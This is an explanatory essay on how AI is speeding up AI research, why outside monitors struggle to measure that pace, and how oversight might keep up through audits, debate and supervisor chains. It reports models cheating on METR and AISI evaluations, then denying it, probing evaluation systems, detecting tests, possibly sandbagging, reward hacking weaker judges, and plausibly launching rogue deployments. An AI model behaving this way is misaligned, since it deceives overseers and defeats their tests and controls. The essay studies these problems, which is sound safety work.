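Now suppose AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If the ratio is less than 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

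For example, let $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which gives a ratio of 1.5. When software doubles, so does research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.75} \approx 1.68$. The greater difficulty multiplies it by $2^{-0.5} \approx 0.71$. Together they make growth about 1.19 times as fast. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio is 0.75. The greater difficulty then halves the growth rate, and the net effect is a factor of about 0.84. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the next ones take the following number of months:

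| Doubling of software | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| Third | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Total | 43.7 | 87.4 |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so regularly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 75 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must stop being true before then, but it can't be used to predict when.

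In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, call the ratio the returns to research effort. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and estimated central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues caution that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

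The ratio determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. The ratio is also 1.5 with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, yet each doubling of software makes growth only 7% faster. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't establish that the ratio is above 1. Progress can speed up for a while even with a ratio below 1, because research effort rises faster than software alone would raise it while AI takes over more of the work. The model assumes that AI does all the research, which was not yet true in 2026. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from automation were still below the level that would trigger an explosion, but were probably approaching it.

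### What could slow it down

Compute for experiments is the most disputed obstacle. An AI company could run a million more AI researchers and still lack the compute to test their ideas. If the ratio is 1.5 when research labour and compute grow together, Greenblatt's equation implies that it falls to $1.5 \times 0.55 \approx 0.83$ when compute stays fixed, because only labour's exponent of 0.55 then counts. Progress would slow down instead of accelerating. With a starting ratio of 1.9, it would still accelerate, but only just.

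The calculation assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute needed for experiments, which is the main point in dispute. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. A small experiment may reveal little about what will work in a model thousands of times larger. But researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and more research could make them better at it. Models that choose experiments well would also get more out of the same compute. Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has enough data to settle the question.

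Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. That limit rises as AI takes over more of the remaining work, so progress could keep accelerating if automation advances quickly enough. But nobody knows which tasks will be automated last.

Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. Developers can get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. It is unclear how much either approach can help.

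A shortage of training data limits AI less in AI research than in most other fields. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. But in mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research is similar, since an agent can change a program and measure whether the change improved it. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it does at most other things.

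METR looked for limits on algorithms, compute and data at Anthropic and found none likely to prevent further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this because its view of the limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Economists can't properly estimate the returns to research effort without knowing how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and only the companies have those figures.

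## Why independent monitors struggle to document the pace

An *independent monitor* is an organization outside the AI developers that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. METR is private, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. Both have seen far more of the frontier companies' work than most outsiders, but they still have trouble establishing how fast AI is improving, and even more trouble proving it to people who can't see the same evidence.

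### Getting inside

Anyone can pay to test a released model, but a company's unreleased models are better evidence of how fast it is moving now. Even a released model may do more for its developer than for a customer. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies can run their models with vastly more computing power than outsiders can.

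Monitors therefore have to ask companies for access. In the first half of 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded, as no one could have by testing products, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

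METR's later assessment of Anthropic went deeper. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees on a wide range of topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, running analyses and commenting on the results. Their help was generous, but it meant that METR relied on Anthropic to gather much of the evidence about the company.

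AI companies don't pay METR, but they give it access and free tokens, both of which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A monitor that depends on companies for its tools has some reason not to offend them. METR doesn't seem to have held back, since it criticized Anthropic's public account of the acceleration on the same day it published the assessment. But the public would find it hard to tell if a more timid monitor were holding back under the same terms.

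### What METR could not publish

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. OpenAI's terms for an evaluation in June were stricter in one respect, because its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

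ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explains the redactions. He said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

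His second reason is a good reason to withhold some of the evidence. If a particular technique had sped up Anthropic's research, describing it would help competitors do the same, and the risks METR worries about would arrive sooner. The reason is weaker for figures that show how fast the company is moving but not how it does so, and weaker still for withholding evidence from a government agency that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

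According to METR, much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how the evidence fits together. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't compare it with what they know from elsewhere. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for such an important question.

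### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic is more open than most of its competitors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes with approval that the company's 186-page risk report of August 2026 contained a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgment, because its models were doing too well on its most concrete tests for the scores to show further improvement.

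METR read both the public report and a private version. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

1.97 is still below 2, and the two sides may also have been making different comparisons. METR compares the present rate of progress with an earlier one, while Anthropic compares progress with AI to progress without it. If progress is twice as fast as before, but would be only 1.2 times as fast without AI, as METR's guess implies, then AI makes research $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$ times as fast. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed, even if it was progressing twice as fast as before.

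The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at two years of progress in one year, whether observed or only expected. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

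Both therefore agree that the threshold applies but disagree about why. An outsider with the right data can check an observation, but to check an expectation she also needs the company's forecasts and its reasons for them. Without this information, she can't say when Anthropic crossed the threshold, so she can't judge whether it strengthened its safeguards on time.

An earlier case shows the difference a careful reader can make. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR found too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence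 alone.

By the time that review came out on May 8, Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. METR's review of the August report took until November 5, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training two more models between August and October. So even a thorough review tends to be out of date by the time it is published. Annual reports have the same problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update to the International AI Safety Report in the year it first appeared, partly because reasoning models had gone from a novelty to an everyday tool.

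Many AI companies disclose little about their systems. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score AI developers out of 100 for openness, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. Developers were especially reluctant to disclose their training data and training compute, which anyone explaining the pace of AI needs to know. The Stanford AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, reports that leading developers no longer publish basic facts such as the size of their models. People who track AI have to estimate the missing numbers or do without them.

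### How a time horizon works

More access would help less if the measurements were unreliable, and some are becoming so. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best known of these, METR's *time horizon*. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. For example, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) sets out to explain. It means that the model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that the model worked for nearly five hours.

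To estimate a time horizon, METR first pays programmers to do a range of tasks, and times them. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, $h$ is its 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply its success falls each time tasks double in length. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. This is nearly the same formula as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that the difficulty of a task comes from timing people instead of from the scores of other models. The result is in hours, which are easier to interpret than points.

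A model with a time horizon of 2 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 succeeds at 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It has an 80% chance of success on tasks about 24 minutes long. Someone who needs reliable work will therefore find the model much less impressive than they would expect from its two-hour time horizon.

### When the tasks run out

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Strong models fail too few of METR's tasks for this. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

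Suppose METR had to rely on five tasks of 20 hours each, with $\beta$ still at 0.6. A model that completes two of them has an estimated time horizon of about 12.5 hours. Completing three raises the estimate to 32 hours, and completing four raises it to 99. If the model completes all five, the estimate has no upper limit, because any sufficiently long time horizon fits the result. The real estimate is steadier because METR uses all its tasks, but the long ones largely determine how high it can go.

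*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker, who put the estimate at 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours. Many people still took the result as a sign of acceleration, since it was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older.

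The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans about 3.7 doublings. Lee gives the usual pace as one doubling every six or seven months, so the interval covers about two years of progress. That is too imprecise to show whether progress sped up over one winter.

METR could add longer tasks. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. METR's *Updates* show that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could afford hundreds of such trials. I think finding the people would be harder. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting weeks, since they would have to leave their jobs.

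Longer tasks also tend to be messier. In a real month-long project, goals change and people disagree about whether the result is good, so there may be no program that can grade it. Automated grading is already a problem with short tasks. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment with recent AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automated tests.

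Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported METR's results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Asking the people who use it

If tests are running out, monitors could ask researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A trial METR ran in early 2025 gives it good reason to distrust such answers.

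One study recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

That result is too old to be used to judge the AI of late 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a follow-up that began later in 2025. In it, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted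 it. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

The first trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, even just after finishing the work, but it doesn't show how to correct the figure of 12. The programmers thought they were working at about 1.25 times their normal speed, when the real figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. If the figure of 12 is inflated by the same factor, the true figure is 8, which is still far above the doubling that METR found for the company. Larger errors of judgment could explain the rest of the difference, and so could the parts of research that don't go faster when one person does.

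### Models that cheat

Models can also spoil a measurement by cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

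The time horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports:

| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

None of these ways of scoring a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out discards the data for several of the longest tasks, which METR needs most. METR considered none of the resulting numbers robust, but it did conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. A monitor can therefore sometimes reach rough conclusions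 about a model even when it can't measure the model's abilities precisely.

Other models cheat too. AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked them about the cheating, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. When a setup error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI said this could have worked if those systems had been less secure.

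More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests, so AISI attributes the cheating mainly to how developers train them. That suggests developers could reduce it. But less cheating would not necessarily reassure METR, which found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat comforting because it was so easy to see. METR warned that a much better-behaved successor might only have learned to avoid detection.

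### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be under test. A driver who spots a police car slows down, so her speed at that moment is poor evidence of how she drives at other times. Likewise, a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or hide some of its abilities.

AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic calls such awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*.

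The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model had the same suspicion in its ordinary work. If it did so 90% of the time, it could hardly tell tests from reality and might behave much the same in both, but if it did so only 5% of the time, its behaviour in tests would be a much poorer guide. Suspicion also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

In November 2026, METR's researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Models often detected that an environment looked fake, or that a task was a honeypot, designed to tempt them to misbehave. This is a problem for alignment tests in particular, because a model could show its full ability on capability tests but behave better than usual when tested for honesty.

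A model might recognize a capability test and deliberately do badly, which would make progress look slower than it is. Cheating usually makes progress look faster, so monitors can't assume that test results always err in the same direction.

Researchers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If the model stops writing down these suspicions, it will appear less aware of tests even if nothing else has changed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

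### Evaluators who stay

METR visited Anthropic for 11 weeks. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company all the time, which would largely solve the access problem. They could study a new model before its release and see changes in the pace of research as they happened.

Monitors with inside access could also reduce evaluation awareness, because they could look at what models do in the company's ordinary work instead of inventing a test. Such access has already proved useful in small cases. METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses both times.

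But even an evaluator with full access may be unable to share what it finds. Anthropic's redactions would have been just as damaging if METR had stayed for a year. Embedded evaluators need the right to publish their findings, or at least to report all of them to a public authority, and no company is likely to grant that right without limits.

Independent monitors need an AI company's consent, unless the law requires the company to admit them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies do not, but wants other measures for pacing AI to apply to the whole industry. A company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, perhaps just when the findings become embarrassing.

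Evaluators are also in short supply. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a complaint that METR and other independent organizations feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough and to read all the safety claims that developers make. METR's $71 million is a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic took in about that much every nine or ten hours in the third quarter of 2026.

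### Figures that companies have to report

A law could require companies to report certain figures on a fixed schedule. In its 2025 *AI action plan comment*, METR asked the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. It also recommended preparing rules requiring developers to report training runs and deployments above a certain size.

Useful metrics would include the scores of unreleased models on a fixed set of tests and the breakdown of research spending that economists lack. Officials would also want to know how much research AI does with little supervision and how often its work goes unreviewed.

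Mandatory reports remove the need for consent, so companies could no longer publish only in the years when the numbers looked good. They also offer an answer to McCandlish, because a company could give the sensitive figures to officials or approved auditors while the public received the overall rate. Most people would then be relying on someone else's judgment, but a company would find it harder to mislead several independent readers than one.

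Requiring companies to report figures doesn't make those figures good measures of research progress. Anthropic has disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. To infer from this how much more research they did, Kwa had to assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is only fourfold. A company could also change what it counts as research to look slower and avoid a threshold. Auditors could catch some of this if they had access, so mandatory figures are much more valuable when combined with embedded evaluators.

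### Watching from outside

*Open-source intelligence* means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can obtain, such as satellite pictures of data centres, job advertisements and published research. Monitors need no permission to gather this information, none of it is redacted, and anyone who doubts a conclusion can check the evidence.

METR has also searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI had sped them up. It sorted human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun too, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

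Independent monitors can most easily observe large physical things, especially data centres. That works well if progress depends on how much computing power companies use for training. But METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so a monitor who estimated progress by counting data centres could have missed the acceleration. Satellite pictures also wouldn't show whether the company used more of its chips for experiments, as Tadepalli argues it did.

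Public discoveries are better evidence of what AI can do, but they come late. A company may use a model for months before the public sees the results.

Stock-market listings provide another source, because securities law requires a company to warn investors about its risks. In Anthropic's 261-page prospectus, 80 pages cover these risks. But lawyers write these pages to protect the company from lawsuits, and investors don't need to know how many months of progress the company makes in a year.

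None of this gives outsiders access to the internal models or solves the problems with the tests. It may be most useful for catching contradictions. If a company reports steady progress and its models then suddenly solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, either the report is wrong or the company's metrics no longer measure what matters.

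## Whether checking can grow as fast as what has to be checked

An AI company's engineers are free to read and reject any code that a model writes, but they may not have time to read it all, and as models improve they may not understand what they read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow.

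### More code than people can read

In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that over the third quarter, the company's engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If they spend as many hours on review as they did then, code that would have received an hour of review in 2024 now gets less than 80 seconds.

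Hiring doesn't solve this, because the figure is per engineer, and every new engineer also produces code that needs review. Spending more time on review helps, but not enough. If an engineer reviewed code for 5 hours a week in 2024 and now does it for 40, each line still gets less than a fifth of the time it used to get.

The true drop may be smaller. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't define a contribution or make clear how much of the code is deployed without human changes. Anthropic had put the increase at eightfold for the second quarter, so either output rose more than fivefold in three months or the two figures count different things. But Anthropic was already calling human code review a new bottleneck before the third quarter.

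He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company through a similar shift from January 2024 to April 2026. Its developers submit each code change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before the change becomes part of the product. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. People reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

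With more reviewers, people left written comments on about two thirds more pull requests. But the total number of pull requests tripled, so the share with such comments fell from about 39% to 21%. The code didn't visibly get worse, and developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of the changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate doesn't capture flaws that nobody has noticed yet. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or faults may be building up in code that nobody has read.

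In public software projects, people check AI's code more than they did at first. Of the projects that received pull requests from AI agents, 34% accepted all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or only a review by AI, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment.

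AI reviewers help, but they haven't solved the problem of having too much code to review. In a survey of 2,590 people for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI to review code, but the answers didn't support the idea that doing so eliminates this problem. AI review could still be helping, since the people who turn to it may be those with too much to read. When Anthropic tested its own AI reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have been a real improvement, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

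### What a check costs

If $N$ things need checking, each check takes $c$ hours of a person's time, and people have $H$ hours in total, then they can check everything only while

$$cN \le H.$$

When $N$ grows 45-fold and $H$ stays the same, $c$ has to fall 45-fold. In mathematics, it can fall by much more than that.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the proof's length and author don't matter. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean rejects any step that a wrong sign makes invalid. The Xena Project,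 which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Mathematicians have to check the other 400 or so papers in the ordinary way.

For the other papers, someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the theorem the paper describes. This takes longer if the statement is complicated, but not if the model writes a longer proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean and knows the definitions can therefore check a thousand-page proof of a one-line theorem in an afternoon.

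The method works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Nobody can define a good email program that exactly, let alone a good research plan. Engineers use automated tests instead, but the maintainers in METR's experiment would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

Even when a check takes little effort, people may not be able to act on the result. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total. To fix a flaw, they have to reproduce it, change the code without breaking anything else, and release a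 new version, which users then have to install. Some reports may have been too recent for a fix to be finished.

Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during the autumn. The comparison is rough, because many of those may have been minor, but it suggests that an organization can fix flaws quickly when it finds them itself and has the staff and authority to repair them. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program has the authority but not the staff. Of the five steps of control, AI has made noticing much faster for both, but acting much faster only for Anthropic.

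### Checking a sample

When there is too much research for people to read, they can still read a random part of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those people have to explain the work without help from AI. If nobody on the team understands an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until someone does.

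The number of audits depends on how common the problem is, not on how much AI produces. If people fail to understand a fraction $f$ of the work, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 25% of a company's work would fail an audit, auditing 17 pieces at random has a 99% chance of revealing a failure, whether the company has completed 1,000 pieces of work or a million. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

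Random audits take little effort and can reveal that a company understands less and less of its own research, but they are unlikely to find a rare disaster. If one change in 10,000 contains deliberate sabotage, 17 random audits have a 0.17% chance of finding it. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing the riskiest work, but they need to know what makes it risky. The audits also test only whether people understand the work, and a team can clearly explain a method that has a serious flaw.

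To catch rare problems, a company has to check everything its AI agents do, which is more than people can manage. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Because the agents work around the clock, each employee would have to follow about 24 of them at once, even if all employees spent their entire 40-hour week watching agents. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a company also has to monitor models while they work, in addition to checking the work they hand in.

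### AI that checks AI

A company can use AI to supervise its AI agents, and the number of supervisors can grow with the number of agents as long as the company pays for the computing power. Anthropic already uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. But a model is harder to supervise when it is more capable than its supervisors, a problem researchers call *scalable oversight*.

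In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one method, *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer, because each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes.

In theory, debate saves an enormous amount of reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a version in which one system, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to a single step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step. If the calculation has $s$ steps, the judge needs to read at most

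$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits: $\log_2 s$ to learn which step Bob means, and three to compare Alice's result for that step with its two inputs. For a calculation with about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. If the calculation becomes 45 times as long, the judge has to read only about six more.

This would solve the problem of volume if all work were like a calculation. But the proof assumes that Bob finds any error, that every step is clearly right or wrong, and that the judge reads the bits correctly. When researchers argue about whether an experiment was worth running, they may have no single step to point to.

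Experiments with real judges have gone less well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. Panels of judges with weighted votes did best, at 65%.

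Debate clearly helped these judges, but a company that relied on a single such judge would still make the wrong decision about 42% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Each side had only three turns of at most 100 words, so longer debates might work better. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance.

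Weak judges may do better when the models they oversee cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two models settle their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made the stronger judges' results slightly worse. People supervising superhuman AI would be weak judges, so the method may suit them, but two cooperating models could also agree on something false.

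### Training against a weaker judge

Developers also want to use AI judges' verdicts to determine which behaviour to reward in training. The model being trained can then learn to exploit the judges' mistakes instead of doing the task well, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate stops a model from learning to fool its judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on an AI judge's verdicts.) They trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of this training and used them to see when the judge was being fooled. Without debate, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With debate, in which a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for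 much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic needed a limit too. When it could write without one, it learned to write long critiques, which impressed the judge, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They could see and correct this in mathematics, but telling a convincing critic from a correct one would have been harder in tasks without known answers, which are the ones that most need an AI judge.

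AI can speed up research on supervision itself. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But they were working on the part of the problem that a computer could grade, people had designed the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

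### Chains of supervisors

If a model can supervise another that is slightly more capable, developers could build a chain in which people check the first model, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

They had language models play four games in which a supervisor tries to stop an opponent:

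- in Mafia, a party game, the supervisors try to identify a secret killer among the players;
- in Debate, the supervisor judges which debater is right;
- in Backdoor Code, it looks for a flaw that the opponent has deliberately hidden in a program;
- in Wargames, it tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. A supervisor with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

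$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

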